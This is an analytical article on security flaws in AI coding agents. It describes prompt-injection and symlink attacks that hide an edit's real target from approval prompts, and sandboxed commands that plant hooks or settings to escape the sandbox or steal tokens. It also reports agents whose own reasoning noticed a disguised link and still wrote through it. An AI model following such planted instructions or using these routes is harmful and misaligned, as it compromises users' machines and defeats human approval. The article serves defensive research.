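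Adding a folder to Cursor's `additionalReadwritePaths` can disable `privateTmp`, a setting that hides the machine's shared `/tmp` folder from sandboxed commands. According to Cursor's documentation, this happens if the added folder is `/tmp`, contains it or lies inside it. The command still runs, with a message in its error output, so a user who doesn't read that output could easily think the protection is on.

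On Windows, permission to write in one project could carry over to another. Codex's sandbox relied on an identifier in folders' permission lists to let its commands write, and all workspaces originally shared one identifier. If Ana used Codex in `app` on Monday and in `shop` on Tuesday, a command on Tuesday could presumably still write to `app`. A change of February 3, 2026, in the copy of Codex at git.halfakop.ru, gave each workspace its own identifier, which isolated the projects. Temporary folders and additional roots kept the shared identifier, which suggests that a folder added for one project may still be writable from another.

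A root in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is weaker than a sandbox root. An agent program can send an MCP server a list of roots, the folders the server is supposed to work in, but the list does not restrict the server's process. The server has to check for itself that every path is inside those folders, and it can get the check wrong, as Anthropic's Filesystem server did. Codex's permission profiles do not restrict MCP servers either. If a user removes a folder from the writable roots, a server that could already write there still can.

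The model can still request more access. Since early 2026, a Codex tool call has been able to specify additional folders that a command needs, and OpenAI lists permission requests among the actions that require approval. The user decides by default, but Codex can also send these requests to a reviewer agent, so a second model may approve a folder that the first one chose.

These requests can contain relative paths. According to a February 27 change elsewhere in the copy at git.halfakop.ru, Codex resolves them from the command's working directory, which the model also sets. A request for `../data` means `/home/ana/data` if the command runs in `/home/ana/app`, but `/home/ana/app/data` if in `/home/ana/app/src`. A user who sees only the relative path cannot tell which folder would become writable.

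## Approval prompts that hide the real file

A symbolic link can hide the destination better than a relative path does, because the prompt can show a full absolute path that still names the wrong file.

Suppose Ana's `shop` folder contains a link named `theme.json` that points to `/home/ana/.zshrc`, her shell startup file. The model asks to edit `theme.json`, and a simple agent handles the request like this:

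```
function edit(path, text):
    ask the user: "Edit " + path + "?"
    if the user agrees: write text to path
```

The prompt shows the same path the agent writes to, but the kernel follows the symlink in that path, and Ana can't see this. She thinks she is approving a change to the shop's colours, but the new lines run the next time she opens a terminal.

The containment check may have worked perfectly here. The program noticed that the edit needed permission and asked for it, which makes Ana the last safeguard. She can enforce the boundary only if the prompt names the file that will change. The prompt also has to appear before the write. Afterwards she can only undo the change, and by then a new terminal may have run the planted lines. A safer version resolves the path first:

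```
function edit(path, text):
    t = canonical(path)           # if this fails, refuse
    ask the user: "Edit " + t + ", reached through " + path + "?"
    if the user agrees and path still leads to t: write text to t
```

The last line repeats the check because a background process could change a link in the minutes Ana may take to answer. The function still needs the usual protection against races and fallback for new files.

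CWE-451, misrepresentation of critical information in a user interface, covers interfaces that hide or misstate something the user needs for a security decision. For example, a browser has this weakness if it shows a bank's address above somebody else's page. This weakness is separate from link following, since an agent that names the real target before following a link still lets the user decide.

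### Six products in the GhostApproval study

*GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports tests of six coding assistants. IT Brew names the researcher as Wiz's Maor Dokhanian. The work began on February 10, when one tool followed a link out of its workspace without a warning.

The main test used a repository containing a symlink disguised as a project settings file, and setup instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to set up the project, it followed the instructions and wrote through the symlink. The targets included a shell startup file and the list of SSH keys that grant access to the user's account. All the products could be made to write outside the workspace, but they differed in what they showed the user and when.

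| Product | What the user saw | When the write happened | CVE | Fix | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before consent | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0, May 27 | Fixed |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | After consent | None | Later versions warn about links; the date of the change is disputed | Rejected as outside its threat model |
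| Augment | No prompt | Without consent | None | None announced by July 8 | Acknowledged on February 24 |
| Cursor | A preview of the change under the link's name | After consent | CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0 | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's path | After consent | Google was still assessing this on July 8 | May 22 | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before consent | None | None announced by July 8 | Acknowledged on June 23 |

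The products need different fixes, although Wiz presents these results as one pattern. In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user could decide before the file changed but saw a misleading name, so showing the target would have helped. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before their buttons appeared, so even a correct name would have come too late, and Augment did not ask for approval.

Writing a change before asking for approval is a reasonable design for ordinary source code, because the user can review the change, run the tests and restore the old version. But it is a bad design for a list of login keys, because an attacker can use a new key before the user clicks Undo. An agent that works this way needs a containment check that is always right, since the user can't catch a mistake before the write.

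Amazon's fix appears to concern that check. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the fault as missing validation of symbolic links, which allowed writes outside the workspace. It does not mention the late button, so Amazon Q may still write ordinary edits before the user reviews them. The faulty component was the language server, a background program that supplies the assistant's features to several code editors. It normally updates itself, so most users only had to reload their editor.

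INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) scores the flaw 8.5 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 under CVSS 3. Wiz rates Amazon Q's flaw as high and Windsurf's as critical, although both products wrote the file before the user could approve or reject the change. Wiz's descriptions of the two flaws don't explain the difference in ratings.

CVE-2026-50549, the identifier assigned to Cursor, also covers the failed path lookup that led Cursor to write to a file without prompting the user. In Wiz's tests, Cursor did show the user the change, but under the symlink's name. Wiz dates the fix to June 5, although version 3.0 had been available since April 2.

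Augment's agent also followed links out of the project when reading files. Wiz put fake Amazon cloud credentials in a file outside the project and added a link to it inside the project. When asked whether the project contained any keys, the agent followed the link and replied in the chat that it did. Wiz had reported both the reading and writing flaws to Augment by February 14. Augment promised an update but had not sent one by July 8.

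Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, took 16 weeks to acknowledge Wiz's report of March 2. Wiz lists the status of both Augment and Windsurf as "In Progress", which may overstate their progress, since neither company had described a repair. Wiz names no fixed version for either product.

### When the model's reasoning named the target

In three of the products, the model's visible text showed that the file was not what its name suggested. Wiz quotes Claude Code's reasoning, which described the file as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file". The approval prompt then showed only the question "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q's reasoning also identified the link before the agent wrote to the file. Augment's chat described the file as a zsh configuration file, and the agent changed it anyway.

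Wiz also attributes the sentence about a zsh configuration file, word for word, to Claude Code. The two products may have produced the same sentence, or Wiz may have misplaced the quotation. The finding about Claude Code doesn't depend on which is true, because both quotations attributed to it describe something other than an ordinary project settings file.

Wiz concludes that the agent knew about the target and the user did not. A simpler explanation than deliberate concealment is that the model and the user got their information from different sources. The model learns about a file from tool output, so if it reads `theme.json` and gets back a page of shell settings, its reasoning may well mention this. The program writes the approval prompt from the `file_path` in the tool call, without checking it against that reasoning.

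Copying the model's remark into the prompt would be a weak fix. The model might not detect the link next time, and an attacker who can influence its edits can probably influence its description of them too. The program can instead use the operating system to resolve the path, and planted text cannot change the result. A model that stopped when it detected a suspicious link would still be a useful extra safeguard, but the models in these tests detected the link and continued.

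### A file copy that changed the agent's settings

A user can also approve a shell command that changes a different file from the one it names. In *SymJack* (2026), Utevsky, who works for the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack on command-line agents that uses a file copy.

The attack begins with a project instructions file, which coding agents read at startup and treat as guidance from the developer. The attacker plants a routine instruction there to copy some media files. One of the supposed videos contains settings for the agent, and its destination is a symlink to the agent's configuration. If Ana approves the copy, the kernel follows the symlink and overwrites the configuration. The new settings register an MCP server, so the next time Ana opens the agent, it starts the server and runs the attacker's code with her full rights.

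The file tools in these coding agents warn about sensitive names such as settings files, but copying a file through the shell bypasses those tools. The approval prompt shows the exact command that will run, but the user can't tell from it which file will change, because that depends on a symlink they haven't seen.

In most of the products, the configuration file was inside the project, so even a containment check that followed the link would have allowed the copy. To block it, the program would have had to recognise the target as a protected file. Cursor's command-line agent asks before it starts a project's MCP servers, so for that product Utevsky pointed the link at the user's global configuration instead.

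Reports of this attack differ on the number of products. The first version of Utevsky's page, dated May 26, 2026, listed five. An update the next day added Codex CLI, bringing the total to six products from six companies. That total counts Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI as one product, and counting them separately gives seven.

| Product | Warning about the link during the tests | Vendor's response by May 27 |
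|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None for the project's settings at first; partial warnings in a later version | Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope, then changed the prompt |
| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | None | Google declined, describing it as users attacking themselves |
| Cursor's command-line agent | None | Cursor declined it as a duplicate of an earlier report about links |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Only for targets outside the project, and without naming the real target | GitHub had not replied |
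| Grok Build | None | xAI had not replied |
| Codex CLI | None | OpenAI declined, calling the attack theoretical and noting that the user approves the copy |

Google fixed the disguised link in Antigravity on May 22 after Wiz reported it, but in the same period declined a report about disguised links in its command-line agents. Google may have treated the reports differently because Antigravity's dialog named the wrong file, whereas the command-line prompt quoted the command correctly. The distinction matters little to users, who are misled about the destination in both cases.

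Cursor's answer was more reasonable, since it accepted that the flaw existed and said someone else had reported it first. But Utevsky tested a version whose number was dated May 20, seven weeks after the editor's fix, so that fix evidently did not cover copies made by the command-line agent.

The result for Codex is surprising because its standard sandbox keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only. The approved copy command presumably ran outside the sandbox, as approved commands in Codex often do. If so, the kernel would have protected the file until Ana approved the command, which made an accurate prompt even more important.

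Utevsky also warns about continuous integration servers, which automatically build and test proposed code changes. Companies often configure agents there to trust the project and approve every tool call, because no one is present to answer prompts. A stranger's proposed change could then trigger the attack without anyone approving it, and a clearer prompt would not prevent this. These servers may hold the keys for publishing a company's software, so an attack could do more damage there than on a laptop.

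### What trusting a folder commits the user to

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report the day after receiving it. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before starting a session there. Anthropic replied that the user had trusted the directory and then approved the edit, and that a malicious link in a trusted directory was outside its threat model.

This position is reasonable because trusting a project already lets its code do a lot, since developers run its build scripts and tests. Utevsky points to earlier research by Adversa in which four command-line agents, including Claude Code, started MCP servers defined by a project as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. An attacker who can already run code that way gains little from a misleading edit prompt. Vendors also need some limit on their responsibility, or they would have to answer for everything an attacker can persuade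 a user to do through a hostile project.

Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. A user who is shown `project_settings.json` when the edit will really change a list of login keys hasn't approved that change. Wiz calls the disagreement a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim to settle it, but it notes that Amazon, Cursor and Google all treated the behaviour as a flaw and fixed it.

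Wiz has the better argument on the narrow question of what a prompt should show. If trusting the folder authorised every later edit, the agent would have no reason to ask about each one. Asking implies that the user still has a decision to make, and they need the file's real name to make it. This holds even if the attacker has other ways in, because a user may decline the project's MCP servers and still rely on the edit prompts.

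The contents of a trusted folder can also change. Ana may have good reason to trust her team's repository, but if an attacker later takes over a colleague's account and commits a link, her next update brings it into the workspace, and the agent need not ask her about trust again.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers a second flaw in the same language server, in which commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically. Amazon assigned this flaw a CVE even though the attack worked only if the user had trusted the workspace.

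According to Utevsky, reviewers for Anthropic's bug-reporting programme cited an exclusion for links and aliased commands used to get around permission prompts. Utevsky thinks this covers shortcuts that developers make for themselves, not links that an attacker puts in a repository, but accepts that both readings are defensible. A report could fall under the exclusion even if the prompt misled the user.

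According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. A change on October 30, 2026, applied a similar rule to the list of recently blocked calls. Users can no longer approve a call from that list unless they can read the whole call, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window.

### When Claude Code began to show the target

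Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about when Anthropic added the link warning. Wiz originally reported that Anthropic had rejected the finding but that current versions warned about links, and that Anthropic declined to comment on whether the report had led to the change. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning in the Edit and Write dialog had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. Anthropic described the change as proactive hardening after an internal review, and its earlier refusal to comment as an automatic reply.

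Wiz's article includes this statement but still lists version 2.1.42 as affected. According to Anthropic's release notes, that version came out on February 13, the day before the report. If the warning had been in every release since 2.1.32, Wiz should have seen it.

| Version of Claude Code | Source of the account | What happened with links |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.32, February 5 | Anthropic's statement to Wiz | The Edit and Write dialog gained a warning |
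| 2.1.42, February 13 | Wiz's tests | The edit prompt showed only the link's name |
| 2.1.128 | Utevsky's tests | Copies over the project's settings produced no warning |
| 2.1.129 | Utevsky's tests | Some copies produced a warning, and some warnings named the real target |
| 2.1.173 and later | Wiz | Claude Code resolved links and warned before writing to sensitive files |

The release notes for 2.1.32 do not mention a warning about links. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because vendors often leave small security changes out of such notes. The rejection of February 15, as Wiz quotes it, is perhaps stronger evidence, because it defends the old behaviour without mentioning a warning that had supposedly shipped ten days earlier. But whoever reviewed the report may not have known about the warning.

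Both accounts could be true for several reasons. The first warning may have covered only certain targets, or Anthropic may have rolled it out gradually. Wiz may have recorded an older version but listed the one that was current when it wrote the report. It may also have tested the VS Code extension, whose prompts can differ from those in the terminal. Neither company has said which explanation, if any, is right.

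Utevsky's tests do not settle the question, because they used shell copies and Anthropic's statement concerned the Edit and Write tools. They do show how much the warnings still depended on the target in version 2.1.129:

- For the project's list of MCP servers, the prompt warned of a sensitive file but named the link.
- For the project's `.claude` folder, the prompt warned that Claude was trying to access that folder.
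- For the user's global Claude settings, the prompt named the real file and called it sensitive.
- For a private SSH key, the main question did not name the target. The name of its folder appeared only in the option to allow access permanently.

Utevsky calls this a partial patch in one place and elsewhere says it removed the deception the attack relied on. The detailed results fit "partial patch" better, because a user could still have chosen the plain "Yes" for the SSH key without noticing where the write would go.

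Links could still avoid a prompt altogether after February 5, according to another entry in the release notes. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code makes edits inside the working directory without asking. Until version 2.1.69, released on March 5, a new file written through a linked folder in this mode could end up outside that directory. The warning in 2.1.32 could not have helped if no dialog appeared.

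### The VS Code extension

Anthropic's VS Code extension had apparently not received the terminal program's improved prompts by November. A security researcher found that version 2.1.322 still showed only the link's path, according to *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026). The extension has more than 30 million installations.

Anthropic again closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to 송, the company replied that the prompt was itself a sufficient control and that the details shown in it were not part of that control. This is harder to defend than the argument about trusted folders, because if the details don't matter, the user is approving an unspecified action. Anthropic had also already chosen to show the target in its terminal program.

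The researcher also reported finding no exclusion for links in the bug-reporting programme's public rules, although Adversa's report had been closed in the spring under such an exclusion. The rules may have changed in between, or the reviewers may have relied on unpublished guidance.

Until a fix arrives, the researcher advises users to run `realpath`, a standard command that prints a canonical path, in a terminal on the path in the prompt. If the result is outside the workspace and every other permitted folder, they should refuse the request. This works for a single suspicious edit, but few people will do it for every prompt in a working day.

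### Refusing writes without a prompt

Claude Code has gained some protections that rely less on the user spotting a bad path. Since early June 2026, its `acceptEdits` mode has prompted the user before writing files that can run code, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). On October 30, Anthropic added a setting that blocks the file tools from writing outside the working directories in every permission mode. If the setting checks the resolved path, it would stop an edit through a link to Ana's `.zshrc` even if she approved the edit.

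The setting would not stop Utevsky's attack, which uses a shell command and can target a file inside the project. Claude Code handles that case by checking the paths in copy and move commands. Until November 9, it did not apply the same checks to commands that used a program's full path, such as `/bin/cp` instead of `cp`. Claude Code can check these commands because their text includes the destination. If Ana instead approves a script that makes the copy, the prompt may show only the script's name.

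## Agent settings that a sandboxed command can write

Utevsky's file copy changed an agent's settings, but the user had to approve it first. A sandboxed command can sometimes make the same change without a prompt, because agents keep some of their settings in the project folder, where the sandbox allows writing. The command never leaves the sandbox, and the harm comes later. Suppose Ana's agent runs a stranger's tests:

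1. One test writes a hook into the agent's settings file in `shop`. The kernel permits this, because the file is under a writable root.
2. The session ends and the file stays on the disk.
3. Ana starts the agent in `shop` the next day. The program reads the settings and runs the hook with her full rights, outside the sandbox.

The sandbox works correctly throughout, because it never covered the program that reads the file. Writing to Ana's `.zshrc` would help an attacker in the same way, but that file is outside the writable roots. Project settings are inside the writable roots because teams share them through the repository.

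*The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, a study by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber that Cymulate published on April 7, 2026, calls this a configuration-based sandbox escape. Vaughan writes that the study confirmed such escapes in five products, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The published part documents them only in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. The security company Pillar separately found a related problem with Cursor's hooks.

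### The settings file that Claude Code did not protect

CVE-2026-25725 affected Claude Code on Linux before version 2.1.2. Anthropic's programmers had anticipated the attack and made settings files read-only inside the sandbox. But for `.claude/settings.json`, the project's main settings file, the protection depended on a condition. In simplified form, Claude Code prepared the sandbox like this:

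```
make the project folder writable
make .claude/settings.local.json read-only
if .claude/settings.json exists: make it read-only
```

Claude Code does not create `settings.json` by default. The file exists only if somebody has configured the project, and Kalendarov and colleagues say most projects don't have one.

| Path inside the sandbox | `settings.json` exists at startup | `settings.json` is missing at startup |
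|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Writable | Writable |
| `.claude` folder | Writable | Writable |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | Read-only | Read-only |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Read-only, so a command cannot change it | No protection, so a command can create it |
| Settings at the next start | Those the user or team wrote | Those the command wrote |

The condition probably comes from how bubblewrap works. It protects a file by mounting a read-only view of the file over its own path, which requires the file to exist. Skipping missing files avoids an error, but it lets an attacker add a hook by creating the file. This risk is easy to overlook because a missing file has no contents to protect.

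Leaving the sandbox on for the next session would not have helped, because Claude Code runs hooks outside it. The trust dialog would probably not have helped either, because Ana had already trusted the folder when she started the first session, before the file appeared.

The flaw exposed Linux users who had enabled Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, and had no project settings file. Cymulate overstates the flaw's reach when it says every project was vulnerable "out of the box".

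Anthropic received the report on January 5, 2026, and deployed a fix on January 21. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), followed on February 6. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25725* lists scores of 10.0 on CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 on CVSS 4.0. The symbolic link flaw that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.64 has the same two scores. Cymulate gives only the 7.7 and labels it CVSS 3.1, evidently by mistake. The official MITRE record (2026) includes a note, made on the day of publication, that there was no known exploitation.

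According to the security company SentinelOne, version 2.1.2 protects `settings.json` even when it is missing at startup. Users who could not update could protect the file by creating an empty one before starting the sandbox.

SentinelOne also tells users to look for unknown hooks in `~/.claude/settings.json`. That settings file is in the home folder, but the flaw concerned the one in each project, so someone who followed this advice could miss a planted hook. Updating would not remove the hook, because the new version cannot detect that a sandboxed command wrote the file. Anyone who used the sandbox on an older version should therefore check the `.claude` folder in each project.

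### A settings directory shared with Gemini CLI's container

Kalendarov and colleagues found that on both Linux and Windows, Gemini CLI mounted the user's `.gemini` folder in its sandbox container with write permission. This folder holds the user's settings and is in the home directory, outside the workspace. A sandboxed process should not have been able to reach it, since Google's documentation says the sandbox can access only the current project by default.

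Gemini CLI probably mounts the folder because its container runs the whole agent, not just the shell commands, and the agent needs the user's settings and sign-in stored there. Every other process in the container, including tests written by a stranger, gets access to them too.

On Linux, the researchers used this access to add a startup hook to the settings file. The next time the user launched Gemini CLI, the hook ran on the host before any container had started. Gemini CLI reads the user's settings whatever folder it starts in, so a hook planted by tests in `shop` could run when Ana next worked on `app`. In Claude Code, a planted hook runs only in one project.

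The folder also held an OAuth token, a credential that lets a program use the user's Google account without the password. A process in the container could read the token and send it elsewhere without waiting for another launch. Making the folder read-only would have stopped the planted hook but not this theft. According to the researchers, the token covered the user's access to Google Cloud and stayed valid until revoked. The damage would depend on what the account could do there, so a company administrator's token might expose far more than a hobbyist's.

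Docker's sandbox for Gemini CLI avoids the problem. According to Docker's *Gemini*, the sandbox does not share the user's `.gemini` folder and picks up only the project's settings. The user can store an API key with Docker instead.

### Looking for the container program on Windows

Gemini CLI had another weakness that took effect only when the tool was started again, this time involving a program instead of a settings file. When one Windows program starts another by name alone, Windows can look in the current folder before the system folders. Gemini CLI searched for the container software this way, so a file with the right name in the project folder would run with the user's rights before the container existed.

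The file could arrive with a cloned repository. A process in the container could also write it to the project folder, which the container shares with the host, and then crash the session so that the user would restart it. Neither method required a flaw in the container software.

Gemini CLI ran the search only when the user asked for the sandbox, so only users who had turned it on were exposed to this attack, including those who did so as a precaution before opening a suspicious repository. Cymulate's complaint that the option gives "a false sense of security" seems fair here.

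Vaughan (2026) reports that Cymulate later found a similar error in OpenAI's Codex desktop app for Windows, which looked for Git in the folder the user had just opened. The usual fix is to start programs by their full path, or at least to leave the project folder out of the search. Codex already leaves it out on Linux, where it uses the first copy of bubblewrap on the system's search path that is outside the current working directory, according to *codex-linux-sandbox*.

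### Codex CLI and the missing `.codex` folder

Codex CLI, which reads a project's settings from the `.codex` folder, had almost the same gap as Claude Code. OpenAI's code change *feat* had made that folder read-only in the sandbox if it was directly under a writable root. The change's automated test used one writable root with a `.codex` folder and one without, so the programmers had considered projects that lacked the folder but apparently concluded that such projects needed no rule.

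Most new projects have no `.codex` folder. In those projects, Codex's file tool could create the folder and a settings file in one edit without user approval, because the standard mode doesn't require it for edits inside the workspace. A model following planted instructions could therefore write the settings that Codex would load at its next start.

Kalendarov and colleagues describe two ways to exploit writable settings in Codex. Codex can run a command after each of the agent's turns, normally to show a desktop notification, and it runs that command outside the sandbox. An attacker who sets this command can run code on the host while Codex still shows the sandbox as enabled, and the sandbox does still apply to everything else. The attacker can instead change the settings to turn off the sandbox, the approval prompts and the warning about full access, then add instructions to a file that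 the model reads at startup, so that the model runs the commands itself. This second method is less certain to work because the model has to follow the instructions.

OpenAI closed the report as informational on February 24, eight days after receiving it. Its stated reasons were that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to `.codex/config.toml` required the user's approval even with `--full-auto`, an option that reduces approval prompts.

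Cymulate replied the same day that prompt injection was only how the attack was delivered, and that the flaw was the lack of protection for a folder that controls security. It also said that the approval OpenAI described did not appear when the folder did not exist, and pointed to a video of the whole sequence.

Cymulate was right on both points. Excluding prompt injection is as hard to defend here as it was in Cursor's first answer to Ravia, and OpenAI had itself accepted the 2025 flaw, in which the model chose the writable root, as a vulnerability. OpenAI's statement about approval was true when a `.codex` folder already existed, but the report was about the case where it didn't.

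### What Google and OpenAI changed later

OpenAI did not reply to the rebuttal, and on March 19 Bugcrowd, the service that handles its bug reports, confirmed the closure. A week later, OpenAI merged a fix in *codex-linux-sandbox*. According to its description, if `.codex` did not exist, the agent could create files there without the approval that later edits required. Cymulate had described the same condition, though the change does not mention Cymulate. OpenAI's release notes list the fix under version 0.118.0.

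Cymulate's April 7 article still says that OpenAI had not fixed the flaw. OpenAI had fixed it in the code 12 days earlier, but Cymulate had little chance of knowing, since the last answer it received was that the decision stood.

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymulate's report | January 5 | January 7 | February 16 |
| Vendor's decision by April 7 | Accepted, with a bounty | None | Closed as informational |
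| Repair by April 7 | Version 2.1.2 | None | Merged on March 26, without telling Cymulate |
| Later repair | None needed for this flaw | Version 0.60.0, September 16, for the settings directory | None found for Windows |

Google took much longer. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change in version 0.60.0, released 252 days after the report, that isolates the settings directory in sandbox containers. Version 0.61.0, released eight days later, further hardened the sandbox's file system boundaries. The notes give only the titles of these changes, so it is unclear whether a process in the container can still read the sign-in token.

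By then, Gemini CLI had stopped serving personal accounts, so people who used it with a personal account never had this fix while the service worked for them. A token stolen before June could have remained valid after they stopped using the program.

No title in the release notes from mid-August to mid-October mentions the search for the container program on Windows. Google may have fixed the search under a vaguer title or in an earlier release. Version 0.36.0, released on April 1, added a native Windows sandbox (Google, *Gemini CLI release notes*, 2026). This sandbox does not use a container, so users who choose it presumably avoid the search.

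What a company counts as a flaw seems to depend a lot on the type of report. Cymulate calls Anthropic's response exemplary and treats the contrast between the companies as a difference in attitude. The evidence for this is limited, because in the same year Anthropic rejected the reports from Wiz and Adversa about misleading prompts, while Google fixed Wiz's finding in Antigravity.

### Protecting a path before it exists

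The direct fix is to protect the settings path even if nothing exists there. This is easy on macOS because a Seatbelt rule applies to a path, and the file need not exist. OpenAI's fix denies writes to `.codex` and everything below it, so a command cannot create the folder. This difference between macOS and Linux may also explain why Anthropic's advisory concerned only Linux.

If part of a protected path doesn't exist, Bubblewrap has nothing to mount over, so Codex mounts `/dev/null`, a special file that is always empty, at the first missing part. A command that tries to create `.codex/config.toml` then fails because `.codex` already exists and is not a folder. Codex does the same if part of a protected path is a symbolic link, which stops a command from redirecting the path. Codex also runs its file tool in the sandbox, so the fix covers file edits as well as shell commands.

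Codex on Linux skips a missing `.git` or `.agents` because such a mount would leave a placeholder in the real project. According to the entry at git.halfakop.ru, a placeholder for `.agents` would not confuse Git, but OpenAI did not want an automatic rule to leave one behind. This seems like the wrong choice, because `.agents` also holds agent configuration and an empty file is a small nuisance. On macOS, Codex protects all three names even when they are missing.

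OpenAI's documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, still describes `.codex` as read-only when it exists as a directory, which was the behaviour before the repair.

OpenAI deliberately limited the change to the `.codex` folder at the top of the project. It doesn't protect `.codex` folders further down, such as `shop/api/.codex`. That could matter if Ana has already trusted the project and later starts Codex in `shop/api`.

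A sandbox's list of protected files has to name every file that the agent treats as settings, and those files are not always in one folder. Check Point Research describes how Claude Code reads `.mcp.json` in the repository and starts the MCP servers listed there. A rule for `.claude` alone would miss that file. When a vendor adds a new settings file, someone has to add it to the sandbox's list too.

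Cymulate suggests making the whole settings folder read-only, except for subfolders that commands need to write to. New files in the folder are then protected by default, and forgetting an exception only makes a command fail.

### Keeping settings out of the workspace

A vendor could avoid most of this by having the agent read its hooks, sandbox rules and approval policy only from a folder outside the project that sandboxed commands cannot write to. Codex partly does this by ignoring certain keys in a project's settings file.

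Teams would lose a natural place to keep useful shared hooks, such as those that format code or run tests. The project could reasonably still describe these commands, with users deciding in their own settings whether to run them. It could also still choose harmless settings, such as the default model.

Moving the settings file outside the workspace does not help if the sandbox can still access it there. Gemini CLI kept its settings outside the workspace, but the container mounted them.

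Claude Code on Windows had a related flaw that did not involve a sandbox. According to the advisory that Corgea reproduces, CVE-2026-35603 arose because Claude Code loaded a system-wide settings file, meant for administrators, from a folder under `C:\ProgramData` without checking who owned it. Here too, the path did not exist by default. Windows lets ordinary users create folders in that location, so one user of a shared machine could create the folder and supply settings for everybody else. According to OSV (2026), the attack required a shared Windows system and a victim who started Claude Code afterwards.

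An ownership check would have rejected the file. Google added one to Gemini CLI 0.60.0 for system-wide configuration paths. An ownership check would not protect project settings, because a sandboxed command normally runs under Ana's account, so she owns the files it creates.

### Asking again when settings change

Cymulate also recommends that agents ask before running hooks from a settings file they have not seen before. The usual trust dialog does not do this, because it asks about a folder and remembers the answer. A stricter version would remember the contents:

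```
function load_settings(project):
    s = contents of the project's settings files
    f = fingerprint(s)
    if f is not in the approved list:
        show the commands and sandbox changes in s
        if the user refuses: continue without s
        add f to the approved list
    apply s
```

A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text changes. In Ana's case, the new hook would produce a fingerprint that isn't on the approved list, so she would see the planted command before it ran. The list has to be outside every writable root, or the tests could add their own entry. The function also applies the text it has already read rather than rereading the file, because a background process could change the file while Ana is deciding.

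The program must ask the user to trust a project before using any of its settings, and Claude Code has more than once used them too early. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two project settings, hooks and a script for fetching an API key, that could run code before the trust dialog appeared. CraftedSignal's *Claude Code Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Settings Loading Order (CVE-2026-33068)* (2026) covers a flaw in versions before 2.1.53, which read the project's settings before deciding whether to show the dialog. A malicious repository could use those settings to skip the dialog.

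Even in the right order, a prompt is a weaker fix than a read-only path, because a team may change its hooks every week and Ana will get used to accepting the changes. On a build server, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the agent has to ignore settings that no one has approved. Google moved towards this in Gemini CLI 0.41.0, which began enforcing workspace trust when no user is present. In version 0.59.0, Google made the trust check fail closed and began filtering a project's MCP servers in untrusted folders.

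Prompts are still necessary for changes made outside any sandbox, such as a hook that Ana downloads with a colleague's latest commits. A read-only mount inside the sandbox doesn't affect Git running in her own terminal.

Vaughan quotes advice from NVIDIA's AI security team to run hooks and the startup scripts of MCP servers inside the sandbox too, which would reduce the harm from either route. A planted hook would then have no more access than the command that planted it. Some legitimate hooks, such as one that shows a desktop notification, would need exceptions. The agent would also have to refuse any project setting that turns the sandbox off, because otherwise an attacker could plant that setting along with the hook.

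## Host programs and shared folders reachable from the sandbox

A sandboxed agent can plant a file that takes effect outside the sandbox, because code editors, Git and language tools run there and act on project files. The agent may also be able to ask a more powerful service on the machine to act for it, or use a host folder that the sandbox shares too broadly.

On July 20, 2026, the security company Pillar published seven findings, most of this kind, about Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduces the series and argues that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts.

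### Editor features that run project files

When Ana opens `shop`, her editor may look for a Python installation, check which files have changed and load the project's automation without being asked. Three of Pillar's findings used such features in Cursor, which ran the agent's commands in a sandbox but ran these features outside it.

CVE-2026-48124 affected Cursor, which can read hooks in Claude Code's format. Cursor accepted these hooks from `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project, a file the sandboxed agent could write. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) used that file to register a command for the end of the agent's turn, which Cursor then ran with the user's permissions. CVE-2026-25725, the missing settings file in Claude Code, allowed a similar attack, but the attacker had to wait for the next session.

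Claude Code's sandbox on Linux already made `settings.local.json` read-only. Cursor had adopted the file format without this protection, probably because its programmers thought of `.claude` as another product's folder. Cohen calls this a compatibility trap and recommends that Cursor either run hooks in the sandbox or ask before running such a hook, naming the command and the file it came from.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the file could also come with a malicious project, in which case the attack did not require the agent. Version 3.0.0 fixed the flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.5 and a publication date of June 15, more than ten weeks after version 3.0.0 came out.

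Cursor comes with an extension that looks for virtual environments in the project and runs the Python interpreter in each one to learn its version. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the sandboxed agent replace the interpreter with a script, without changing a settings file. The script ran the attacker's commands and then started the real interpreter, so the extension still got a valid answer.

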